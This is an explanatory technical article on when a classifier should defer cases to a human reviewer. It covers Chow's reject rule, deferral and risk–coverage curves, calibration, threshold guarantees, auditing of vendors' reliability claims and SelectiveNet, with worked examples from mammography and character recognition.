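# Deferring to a human on model confidence alone, compared with learned deferral

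## What does a deferral rule decide, and what can it look at?

A deferral rule divides work between a classifier and a human reviewer. The classifier is a program that sorts cases into fixed classes, such as X-rays into "normal" or "suspicious" and posts into "allowed" or "hate speech". For each new case, the rule either accepts the classifier's answer or sends the case to the reviewer, whose answer is used instead. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation on platforms such as Facebook, where an algorithm filters out plainly inappropriate posts and moderators screen the rest. Researchers have developed two families of deferral rules. A confidence rule uses only the classifier's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Learned deferral also uses the reviewer's past decisions to estimate which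 cases that reviewer tends to get wrong.

Breast-cancer screening is one example. In the German national programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and suspicious ones go on to a consensus conference. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated adding a neural network to the individual radiologist's reading, using about 1.2 million examinations from eight screening sites. When the network was very sure that an examination was normal or suspicious, its answer was used. The radiologist decided the remaining cases without seeing the network's output. On data from two sites it had never seen, the network did worse than the average radiologist when it had to decide every case. But in the simulation, the network and radiologist together found more cancers than the radiologist alone (sensitivity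 rose by 2.6 percentage points) and raised fewer false alarms. Dividing the work can help because a classifier that is worse on average can still be better on the cases it is surest of. The company Vara funded the study and employs several of its authors.

Most modern classifiers measure confidence with class probabilities. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the network gives "normal" a probability of 0.93 and "cancer" 0.07, it answers "normal" with a confidence of 0.93, the larger of the two. The confidence rule defers every case whose confidence is below a threshold t. With two classes and t = 0.9, the network keeps mammograms with a cancer probability of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The German scheme works in much the same way but sets the upper and lower limits separately.

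Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and the deferral rate is the share it passes to a human. Coverage depends heavily on the mix of cases. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that published systems triaged between 15.0% and 99.8% of chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share varied largely because some samples came from ordinary screening and others from patients at raised risk of disease. In a study of over half a million real-world images, it was 54.8%.

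Deferral is similar to an older idea called rejection or abstention, in which the classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, regardless of who answers instead. Chow's rule, the classical confidence rule, comes from that setting. In deferral, a specific person answers the cases the classifier passes on, and that person also makes mistakes.

### The joint error and the deferral curve

Let x stand for everything the classifier receives about a case, here the pixels of the mammogram. Model accuracy, a(x), is the probability that the classifier's answer is right given x. Reviewer accuracy, h(x), is the probability that the reviewer is right given the same x. The reviewer may know things that x does not include, such as the patient's history, and may judge the same image differently on another day. h(x) averages over these differences because the deferral rule is applied before the reviewer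 opens the case and uses only x. The review cost, c, is the cost of one human review on a scale where an error costs 1. At c = 0.02, fifty reviews cost as much as one error.

The quantity to minimise is then the joint error:

joint error = P(case kept and classifier wrong) + P(case deferred and reviewer wrong) + c × P(case deferred)

In an invented example, a network decides 600 of 1,000 mammograms and gets 12 wrong, and a radiologist reads the other 400 and gets 20 wrong. Each review adds a penalty of 0.02, so the joint error, including the penalty, is 0.012 + 0.020 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.040 per mammogram. Each mammogram x that the network decides adds 1 − a(x) to the expected total, and each one it defers adds 1 − h(x) + c, where a(x) and h(x) are the probabilities that the network and the radiologist are right, and c is the review penalty.

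Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, write the objective in this form for cascades, where a larger and more expensive model takes the reviewer's place. They point out that it is a special case of Mozannar and Sontag's loss for human experts, so results about cascades often carry over to reviewers. They start from a version that many hospitals would find more natural, which minimizes errors while deferring at most a given share of cases, instead of applying a penalty c to each deferral. Under mild conditions the two versions are equivalent, because every deferral rate can be reached with some value of c.

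The formula makes two simplifications that matter in a clinic. It treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, although Mozannar and Sontag allow the penalty to vary with the case, the true answer and the expert's answer. It also keeps h(x) fixed however many cases the reviewer gets. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) drops the second assumption in a study of retinal photographs, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. It models human accuracy as dependent on the effort spent per image, so when the algorithm takes over one photograph, doctors have more time for a second look at another.

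Varying the threshold traces out the deferral curve, which plots the combined accuracy of classifier and reviewer against the deferral rate. The invented example above is one point on such a curve, with 96.8% accuracy at a deferral rate of 40%. The left end of the curve is the classifier working alone, and the right end is the reviewer working alone. Deferring cases at random gives, on average, a straight line between the two ends, and a useful rule has to stay above it. Rules are compared at equal deferral rates. If two rules both send 30% of the cases to the reviewer, the one with the higher curve at that point has chosen better cases to defer.

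The accuracy–coverage curve looks similar but shows only the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) plots this curve for retinal photographs. When the network referred the 20% of images it was most uncertain about, it was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when the same number were referred at random. Neither figure measures how well a doctor would have done on the referred images. A rule can therefore do very well on this curve even if the reviewer is no better than the network on the images it refers.

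### What each rule has to be given

A confidence rule needs labelled cases, which are inputs with their correct answers. Developers use most of these cases to train the classifier and a smaller part, the validation data, to set the threshold. In the German study, 70% of the women from six sites supplied training data, 15% validation data and 15% test data.

The threshold can still reflect knowledge of the reviewer. For the mammograms, Leibig and colleagues chose their limits by computing, on the validation data, the combined sensitivity and specificity of the network and the radiologists, so a different group of radiologists might have led them to different limits. But the reviewer cannot influence the order in which cases are deferred, which starts with the least confident. Two hospitals that both defer 40% of the same mammograms with the same network defer the same images, even if only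 one has a radiologist who struggles with dense breast tissue. In this sense a confidence rule is expert-agnostic, or "oblivious", as Jitkrittum and colleagues call it.

Learned deferral can change the order in which cases are deferred, but it needs data on the expert's decisions to do so. Mozannar and Sontag assume a training set of triples, each containing a case, its correct answer, and the expert's decision. A model can learn from these triples that a particular radiologist tends to miss a certain kind of lesion. Deferring on confidence doesn't require this data because the classifier already produces a confidence score. Raghu and colleagues had a simple proxy for the algorithm's error, computed from the predicted probability alone, but they found no comparably natural proxy for the doctors' error and had to train a separate model to predict it.

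Collecting the triples takes many expert decisions, especially with several reviewers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) observes that standard training methods ask every expert about every training case. Ten radiologists and 10,000 mammograms would require 100,000 readings, even though the system is meant to reduce the number of readings. Much recent work tries to lower that requirement, though the methods described here all still need some human decisions. DeSalvo and colleagues query at most one expert per case. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) uses active learning, in which the algorithm picks the cases where a human decision would be most informative. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) goes further by generating synthetic decisions for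 each expert from a handful of real ones, in tests with artificial experts and as few as two labelled examples per class.

Hospitals and platforms often have archives of past human decisions, which are sometimes enough to train a deferral rule. The German screening data hold two readings of every mammogram but don't identify the readers, so a rule trained on such records can learn about radiologists in general but not about the one on duty. Once a deferral rule is running, the archive gains human decisions only for the cases the rule defers, which *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats as the normal situation. Nobody records what the reviewer would have said about the cases the classifier kept, so those cases provide no new evidence about h(x).

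### Calibration and ranking

Whether a confidence rule works depends on how well the classifier's confidence is calibrated and how well it ranks cases. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise for every other value. It ranks cases correctly if, of any two, it gives higher confidence to the one it is more likely to get right.

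A classifier can rank its predictions correctly without being well calibrated, and good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. Suppose a classifier gives three groups of images confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and is right on 90%, 80% and 60% of them. It is overconfident on all three, but it ranks them correctly by accuracy, so a threshold of 0.93 sends only the least accurate group to the reviewer. Now suppose another classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.85 and is right on 85% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deferral because no threshold can separate one image from another.

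If the deferral threshold is tuned on validation data, the confidence score only needs to rank cases correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues this using practical targets such as "filter only 20% of cases". To meet that target, one sets the cut-off at the score below which a fifth of the validation cases fall, whether that score is 0.7 or 0.97. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats correct ordering as a weaker requirement than calibration, and as sufficient for filtering out uncertain cases.

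Correcting a classifier's calibration therefore often does not improve deferral. Developers commonly pass a finished classifier's confidence through a correcting function, so that an inflated 0.99 becomes, say, 0.90. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that if the function preserves the order of the scores, the classifier keeps the same cases at any given coverage. Only the threshold's value changes. The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one constant before the softmax. This can change the order of the confidences only when there are more than two classes, and even then Rabanser and Papernot consider the possible gain small. Corrections that sort scores into a few bins can make deferral worse, because cases in the same bin become tied and the choice among them is random.

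Calibration matters when someone calculates the threshold directly from the costs without testing it on data. It also matters for any rule that compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, because comparing 0.9 with 0.85 is meaningful only if both numbers are accurate. A tuned threshold is reliable only for cases like those used to tune it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system was deployed in a trial at 12 British screening sites, without influencing patients' care, the distribution of scores had shifted and the thresholds needed resetting.

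Even a flawless ranking orders cases only by a(x), the model's chance of being right. Suppose the network has an 80% chance of being right on each of two mammograms, while the radiologist has a 95% chance on the first and a 70% chance on the second. Deferring the first improves expected accuracy and deferring the second reduces it, even if review is free, but the confidence rule gives both the same priority. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how common such pairs are and on whether the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses follow any pattern visible in x. If the loss is small, the reviewer's records are not worth collecting, so it matters for which reviewers and kinds of cases the loss is small.

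## What does Chow's rule say, and what does it assume?

The confidence rule goes back to machines that read printed characters. Poor printing and scanner noise can make letters hard to tell apart, so a machine that has to name every letter will sometimes guess. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated the choice between naming a character and rejecting it as a statistical decision problem. The designer assigns a loss to each outcome, and the machine takes the action with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for any wrong answer, and a fixed amount d for any rejection.

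### From costs to a threshold

Take a single case x, and suppose the machine knows the true probability of every class given x. If it answers with a class that has probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the class with the largest probability, p_max, and its expected cost is 1 − p_max. Rejecting costs d. So rejecting is cheaper when

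d < 1 − p_max, or equivalently p_max < 1 − d.

Suppose a smudged character is a 3 with probability 0.6, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and the loss from rejecting, d, is 0.25. Answering "3" has an expected loss of 0.40, so the machine should reject. For a cleaner character with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, answering has an expected loss of 0.20, so the machine should answer. Only the largest probability matters, because every wrong answer carries the same loss. When answering and rejecting have equal expected losses, either will do. Choosing the action with the lower expected loss on each case also minimizes the total expected loss, because the choice on one case doesn't limit the choices on the next.

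If the probabilities are true, p_max equals the model's accuracy a(x), and Chow's rule is the confidence rule with the threshold t = 1 − d. The rejection cost d is then the largest risk of error that the user will accept on any single case. At d = 0.02, the model answers only when p_max is at least 0.98.

If d is high enough, the machine never rejects. With K classes, the largest class probability is always at least 1/K, so rejecting never lowers the expected loss once d reaches 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for the ten digits. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) follows most of the literature in assuming d < 0.5. Under that assumption, rejecting is always better when the classifier has less than an even chance of being right.

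### The error–reject relation

In 1970 Chow published a second paper, on the trade-off between errors and rejections. The reject rate R is the share of cases the machine rejects. The error rate E is the share of all cases, rejected ones included, that it answers wrongly. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write both as integrals of the same function. Let w be the confidence on a case, and let f(w) be the density of w, which describes how common each level of confidence is. Then

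R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(w) dw  and  E(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − w) f(w) dw.

The first integral counts the cases below the threshold. The second goes through the cases above it and adds up their chances of being wrong. If the user raises the threshold from t by a tiny amount dt, the machine rejects f(t) dt more cases. Each of them had a chance 1 − t of being wrong, so the error rate falls by (1 − t) f(t) dt. Dividing one change by the other gives

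dE/dR = −(1 − t) = −d.

*A Multiclass Sequential Hypothesis Test With Applications in Pattern Recognition* (Hong, 1971) lists among the basic properties of Chow's rule that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections at any point equals the rejection cost for which that point is optimal. At the threshold, one more rejection removes d errors on average, where d is the rejection cost.

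The integrals also show that E depends only on f, which anyone can measure by counting how many cases the machine rejects at each threshold. The error rate can therefore be calculated from the reject rates without any correct labels. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 unlabelled characters. Its expected errors are calculated from the midpoint of each confidence band, except the lowest, where the average confidence is assumed to be 0.65.

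| Confidence | Characters | Expected errors if the machine answers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 0.95–0.99 | 140 | 4.2 |
| above 0.99 | 700 | 3.5 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the machine rejects 50 characters and makes about 20 errors on the rest. Raising the threshold to 0.90 adds 50 rejections and removes 7.5 errors, or about one error for every 7 rejections. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 removes one error for every 13 rejections, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 removes one for every 33. As the threshold rises, humans have to handle more characters for each error removed.

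The same reasoning gives two bounds. Each case the machine answers has at most a chance d of being wrong, so the error rate cannot exceed d, as Hong notes. This bound is often loose. In the example, d is 0.20 at the first threshold, but the error rate is about 2%. Each rejected case would have had a chance above d of being wrong, and Hellman and Raviv use this to show that the reject rate is at most the error rate without rejection divided by d. The machine in the example would make about 37 errors if it had to answer everything, so at d = 0.20 it can reject at most about 19% of the characters, and it actually rejects 5%.

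These calculations need calibrated probabilities, though tuning a threshold on labelled data does not. If the machine is right on only 98% of the 700 characters it is surest of, it makes 14 errors there instead of 3.5. The reject counts would be the same, but the computed error rate would be far too low.

### Fixing an error rate or a coverage instead of a cost

Users often cannot say what a rejection costs compared with an error. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) mention the case where the two costs have different physical units, as when a hospital has to weigh missed tumours against hours of reading time. They study two alternatives to the cost-based version. In the bounded-error version (which they call "bounded improvement"), the user sets the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the classifier answers, and the classifier answers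 as many cases as it can within that limit. The bounded-coverage version ("bounded abstention") limits the share of rejected cases, like the cap on deferrals described earlier, and minimises the error rate on the rest. Chow's 1957 paper already offered a criterion of this kind, minimising the error rate for a given reject rate.

Franc and colleagues proved that all three versions lead to rules of the same form. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, then gives that answer if the expected loss is below a threshold and rejects if it is above. If the expected loss is exactly at the threshold, the classifier answers with a fixed probability. Only the threshold and this probability differ between the versions. In the cost-based version, the threshold is d and the choice of probability doesn't matter.

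The bounded-error version is less obvious, because its threshold on the chance of error can be higher than the target error rate. The target applies to the average over all answered cases, so very sure cases can offset riskier ones. Suppose the user of the character reader wants at most 1% errors among the answered characters, and all characters in a band have the same confidence. The 700 surest characters have an expected error rate of 0.5%, and adding the next 140 raises it to 0.92%. The band below has 60 characters, each with a 7.5% chance of being wrong. Answering all 60 would raise the expected error rate to 1.36%, but answering about 11 would keep it within 1%, so the system answers each of the 60 with a probability of about 0.18. If the user instead rejected every character with more than a 1% chance of error, the system would answer only 700 characters, compared with about 851 under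 the optimal rule.

The coin is needed only when many cases share the threshold value, as they can when scores are sorted into a few bins.

The result also covers classifiers that are not the best possible. For any fixed classifier, the best choice of cases to reject depends on that classifier's own expected loss on each case. Any score that ranks cases in the same order as their expected loss is good enough, and Franc and colleagues call it a proper uncertainty score. One of their two methods for obtaining such a score trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss from examples, so the classifier does not have to rank the cases itself.

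### When some errors are worse than others

Counting every error equally can have odd results. Hong constructed an example with three equally common classes, one of which occurs only where it overlaps with the others. For some thresholds the machine rejects that whole region, so it never recognises any member of that class. In his view, minimising the total error rate treats mistakes on this class as if they didn't matter. Many different patterns of error add up to the same total, and a user may find some much worse than others.

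Letting the loss depend on the kind of error answers part of this objection. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states Chow's rule for any loss function: reject when the expected loss of the classifier's answer is at least the cost of rejection. The proof is the same case-by-case comparison as before.

In medicine this can change decisions a great deal. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a rejection. For a mammogram with a cancer probability of 0.04, answering "normal" has an expected loss of 0.04 × 10 = 0.40, so the system should reject the case even though it is 96% confident. It should answer "normal" only below a cancer probability of 0.025, and "cancer" only above 0.75. A single confidence threshold cannot produce such asymmetric limits, but separate upper and lower thresholds can, and the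 German screening scheme had both.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow assumed that the class probabilities were exactly right, but real classifiers only estimate them. If the estimates are wrong but still rank the cases correctly, tuning the threshold compensates for the errors. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) looked at errors that change the ranking because they differ from class to class, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*.

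Their illustration has two classes that overlap, and where they overlap the classifier overestimates the probability of one and underestimates that of the other. For example, suppose a classifier of satellite images labels one pixel "potatoes" with a confidence of 0.85, but the label has a 0.75 chance of being correct. It labels another pixel "carrots" with a confidence of 0.75, but that label has a 0.85 chance of being correct. With d = 0.20, the system should reject the first pixel and accept the second. No single threshold does that, because any threshold high enough to reject 0.85 also rejects 0.75. Separate thresholds of 0.90 for "potatoes" and 0.70 for "carrots" reject the first pixel and accept the second.

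Fumera and colleagues tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, which fall into five classes (sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots). They trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a pixel based on the most similar training pixels. They then searched for the five class thresholds step by step, each time making the change that gained the most accuracy per extra rejection. At every reject rate they report, up to 20%, the class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than the single threshold for both classifiers.

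The size of that advantage is uncertain because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for the comparison, and five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a sample more closely than one can. With a good enough search, class-specific thresholds can never do worse than a single threshold on the data used to choose them, because setting all five to the same value gives Chow's rule. Whether they help on new data depends on how much the classifier's errors vary between classes and how many labelled cases are available to set each threshold. They cannot correct errors that vary within a class, such as overconfidence on blurred pixels of every crop.

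### When the classifier is too simple

Confidence can also mislead because the classifier belongs to a restricted family, meaning its formula can take only certain shapes. Many simple classifiers draw a boundary between two classes and become more confident the further a case lies from it. Applying a threshold to that confidence always rejects the cases in a band around the boundary.

Suppose a classifier uses one measurement x, spread evenly from 0 to 10, to tell class A from class B. Below 3 the instrument is unreliable, and only 60% of cases are A. Between 3 and 6, 95% are A, and above 6, 95% are B. The most accurate boundary is at 6, with the answer "A" below it and "B" above. With d = 0.25, the classifier should reject the cases below 3, where answering has an expected loss of 0.40. But these are the furthest from the boundary on that side, so the classifier is most confident about them.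 A confidence threshold would first reject the cases around 6, where 95% of answers are correct.

In this example, the best confidence threshold rejects nothing, and the expected cost is 0.155 per case. A separate rule, "reject if x is below 3", lowers it to 0.11. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because the classifier then gets the cases between 3 and 6 wrong. Class-specific thresholds don't help either, because they also start rejecting at the boundary.

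This is the argument for a separate rejector, a second function that selects which cases to reject and doesn't have to follow the classifier's confidence. In 2016, Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri proposed training the classifier and the rejector together. The argument is weaker for flexible models, because a classifier that could represent the true probabilities would assign 0.6 to every case below 3, and Chow's rule would then reject the right cases.

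Training two functions together is also difficult. The natural objective is a count of errors and rejections, which computers cannot minimise directly on realistic problems. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and have to show that this leads to the same decisions. According to Charoenphakdee and colleagues, the separate-rejector approach had that guarantee only for two classes and a few specific losses. They also cite work from 2019 in which the extension to more classes lacked the guarantee and ordinary softmax confidence could do better in practice. A separate rejector can represent better reject regions, but training doesn't always produce them.

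### How much the classifier needs to know

Most confidence methods estimate all the class probabilities and then compare the largest with the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, however, that Chow's rule requires knowing only which class is most likely and whether its probability is above the threshold. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the classifier can answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

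This suggests training classifiers to find the threshold directly. For two classes, "positive" and "negative", the method uses two classifiers that weight errors differently. The first is trained with a loss of 0.8 for a false positive and 0.2 for a false negative. If p is the probability that the case is positive, predicting "positive" has an expected loss of 0.8 × (1 − p) and predicting "negative" has an expected loss of 0.2 × p, so the first classifier predicts "positive" when p is above 0.8. The second classifier has the two losses swapped and predicts "positive" when p is above 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the first classifier predicts "positive", and "negative" if the second predicts "negative". Otherwise, p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the system rejects the case.

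With more classes, one such classifier per class is enough. Each separates its class from the others at the threshold 1 − d. Since d is below 0.5, at most one class can have a probability above the threshold. If none does, the system rejects the case.

Avoiding probability estimates allows a wider choice of training methods. Some losses cope well with wrongly labelled training data but cannot produce probability estimates, so the ordinary confidence rule cannot use them. In experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, such losses could help when some training labels were wrong, or when only positive and unlabelled examples were available. They cite a 2008 method by Peter Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp that already avoided probability estimates, but only for two classes, and they place it in the same confidence-based family as earlier work by Radu Herbei and Wegkamp.

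The disadvantage is that the classifiers are trained for one rejection cost d, so a user who wants a different d has to train them again. A classifier with probability estimates needs only a new threshold. This difference matters for drawing a deferral curve, which requires many thresholds.

### One price for every rejection

All these methods use the same d for every case. That is reasonable for a character reader if a clerk retypes each rejected character and almost never makes a mistake, because every rejection then takes about the same few seconds of work. If a radiologist reads the rejected cases, d also has to cover the chance of a wrong reading, which can differ between two images on which the classifier is equally confident. A constant d is then too high for one image or too low for the other.

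Even with a perfect helper, the cost of rejecting a case would not be constant. Soen considers a classifier that is penalized for giving the right answer a low probability, and supposes that every rejected case goes to an ideal model. This model outputs the true class probabilities but is still penalized in the same way for whatever uncertainty remains. The best rule then rejects a case only if the classifier's probabilities differ enough from the true ones. For example, a badly smudged character might be equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. If the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, Chow's rule rejects the character whenever d is below 0.5. Soen's rule does not reject it, because the ideal model could do no better with the same image.

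Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, point out that a constant cost does not reflect the quality of the expert. They instead use a cost that can vary with the case and its correct answer, such as a fixed amount plus a penalty for the expert's errors, as in the joint error.

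## How do neural networks decide when to abstain, and how far can their confidence be trusted?

Chow's rule assumes that the true class probabilities are known, but a neural network provides only estimates, and softmax does not calibrate them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the penalty for a rejection can be just as hard to determine, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. Researchers working on neural networks have therefore mostly fixed a coverage or an error rate in advance and used the outputs only to rank the cases.

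### Selective risk and the risk–coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. A selective classifier has two parts. The prediction function f has an answer for every case, and the selection function g is 1 if the system should use that answer and 0 if it should abstain. Coverage is the average value of g. The selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system answers:

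selective risk = P(case answered and answer wrong) / P(case answered)

Chow's error rate is the same number of errors divided by all cases, including the rejected ones. With a threshold of 0.90, the character reader described earlier answers 900 of 1,000 characters and makes about 12 errors, so its error rate is 1.2% and its selective risk is 1.3%. The relative difference between the two figures grows as coverage falls. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 1% and a selective risk of 10%.

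The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It is the accuracy–coverage curve flipped vertically, so it also leaves out whoever answers the cases the model abstains on. El-Yaniv and Wiener aimed to describe which trade-offs between risk and coverage are possible and to build algorithms that achieve the best ones.

Selective risk, the error rate on answered cases, normally falls as the system answers fewer cases, but it can rise. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases: in every band of confidence, the classifier must be no more accurate on average than it is above that band. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 cases with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, but on only 90 of 100 cases with confidence above 0.9. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers its accuracy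 on answered cases from 92.5% to 90% and sends the reviewer the 100 cases that needed less help. Doku calls bands like this inversion zones and recommends checking for them on held-out data before using any threshold.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained network. The user sets the highest acceptable selective risk, r*, and a small allowed probability, δ, of exceeding it. The algorithm must then find a threshold that meets r* while letting the network answer as many cases as possible.

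They compared two confidence scores. Softmax response is the largest softmax output. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and treats answers that vary a lot as uncertain. The scores did about equally well on two collections of small images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, softmax response was clearly better. When the network answered 60% of the images, about 10% of its answers were wrong with softmax response, compared with more than 20% with dropout.

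The obvious way to set the threshold is to try many values on labelled validation data and take the lowest one with an error rate under r*. This tends to pick a threshold that did well partly by luck. The algorithm, called Selection with Guaranteed Risk, allows for that luck. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence, puts the threshold in the middle, and counts how many cases the network would answer and how many of those answers are wrong. If the network answers n cases and gets k wrong, the algorithm calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving

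Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. At the solution this probability is δ′, so a true error rate above b would make the observed result very unlikely. If b is below r*, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the network answers more cases; otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 labelled cases take ten steps. Using δ′ = δ/10 at each step keeps the chance that any of the ten bounds fails below δ.

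With a small sample, the bound can be well above the observed error rate. Suppose δ = 0.001, so that δ′ = 0.0001, and the network answers 500 of the 1,000 cases without an error. Then (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0001, so b ≈ 1.8%, and the user still can't be promised an error rate of 1%. The gap was much smaller with the roughly 25,000 ImageNet photographs that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for the search. At one threshold, the network ResNet-50 had an error rate of 1.81%, and the bound was 2.00%.

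Their best-known result, obtained with that threshold, guarantees with 99.9% probability that the network's error rate on the images it answers is at most 2%. On a separate set of about 25,000 photographs, the network answered 59% and got 1.89% of those wrong. These figures use the lenient "top-5" standard, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. A classifier that shares work with a reviewer usually has to commit to one class. When only the top class counted, ResNet-50 could answer just 26% of the photographs under the same 2% guarantee, and 65% under a 10% guarantee. Networks more accurate than those of 2017 should be able to answer a larger share, but the method stays the same because it takes the network as given.

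The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a bad one leaves fewer cases above the threshold. The guarantee covers only the average over all answered cases, and only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

### Checking someone else's threshold, and the confidence of language models

A vendor may claim that a hospital can configure its classifier to decide at least 90% of cases with at most 10% errors, without saying which threshold does this. In *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) ask how many labelled cases an auditor needs to refute such a claim. The auditor has to show that every permitted rule fails, because if only one threshold is ruled out, the vendor can name another.

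The test rejects the claim only if every rule that might reach the promised coverage has an error rate demonstrably above the limit. Testing many rules usually requires a correction for the extra chances of a false alarm, but here it doesn't. If the claim is true, some rule meets it, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if the test of that rule gives the wrong result.

The auditor pays in sample size instead. Suppose the vendor may accept any combination of up to K separate stretches of the confidence scale. Let κ be the promised coverage and γ the margin by which even the best rule misses the error limit. For large K and small γ, the required number of cases grows roughly in proportion to

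K (1 − κ) / (κ γ²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Chance alone makes errors look concentrated somewhere on the scale, and the vendor can then point to the rule that leaves out exactly that stretch. A promise of high coverage is cheaper to check because it leaves little room for such choices. In simulations with K = 4, the part of the cost that comes from the vendor's freedom was 4.4 times smaller at a coverage of 90% than at 50%.

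The problem also affects language models used as classifiers. A language model computes a softmax over possible next pieces of text. When it must answer in one word, such as "correct" or "incorrect", the probability of that word can serve as a confidence score, and a threshold works as it does for an image classifier. A long answer has no single such probability, and the probabilities of its words also depend on how the model phrases it.

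Cieślak and Czyżewski examined confidence thresholds on three current vision-language models, which take images as well as text, used as judges. They looked for claims of reliability that no permitted rule meets but that are hard to refute, because the data look like a blend of situations in which one rule or another succeeds. They found such claims in all 60 families of rules they built. They then fixed 30 claims using one part of the data, and 28 had the same property on a part they had not touched. On cleaner data, with several human annotators, the range of such claims was much narrower, and only 3 of 10 had the property on the untouched part. These results don't measure how often the judges' confidence is wrong, but they do mean that the promise "there is a setting at which this model is reliable" gives a buyer little assurance. A buyer who makes the vendor commit to one threshold can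 check it with far fewer labelled cases, because the number needed no longer grows with K, the number of permitted thresholds.

### SelectiveNet: training a network to abstain

All these methods choose a threshold for a network already trained to answer everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that this wastes effort. They compare it to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, from which students choose five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob has to study all ten, so Alice will probably get the higher grade. A network that will hand over 30% of its cases might likewise do better if its training concentrated on the other 70%.

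SelectiveNet has a shared body that turns an image into a list of numbers, and three heads (small output units) that use this list. The prediction head classifies the image. The selection head produces a number g between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if g is high enough. The auxiliary head also classifies the image, but only during training.

Training minimises a loss with three parts. If gᵢ is the selection head's output for image i, ℓᵢ the prediction head's loss on that image, and T the target coverage, the total is

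½ × [ Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + 32 × max(0, T − average g)² ] + ½ × average loss of the auxiliary head

The first part is the selective risk, which weights each image by g, so an image with g = 0.05 counts a twentieth as much as one with g = 1. Training can reduce this risk by improving the answers on images with a high g, or by lowering g on images the network gets wrong.

With the first part alone, the network could do best by keeping a handful of easy images and abstaining on the rest. The second part prevents this by penalising coverage below the target T. If T is 0.8 and the average g is 0.7, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Coverage above the target incurs no penalty. In the experiments, the factor of 32 was large enough to hold coverage near the target during training.

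The third part, the auxiliary head, has to classify every training image, which forces the shared body to learn from all of them. Early in training, the network has not yet learned useful visual features, so its first choice of easy images is poor. Without the auxiliary head, it would settle on that choice and overfit to the wrong images.

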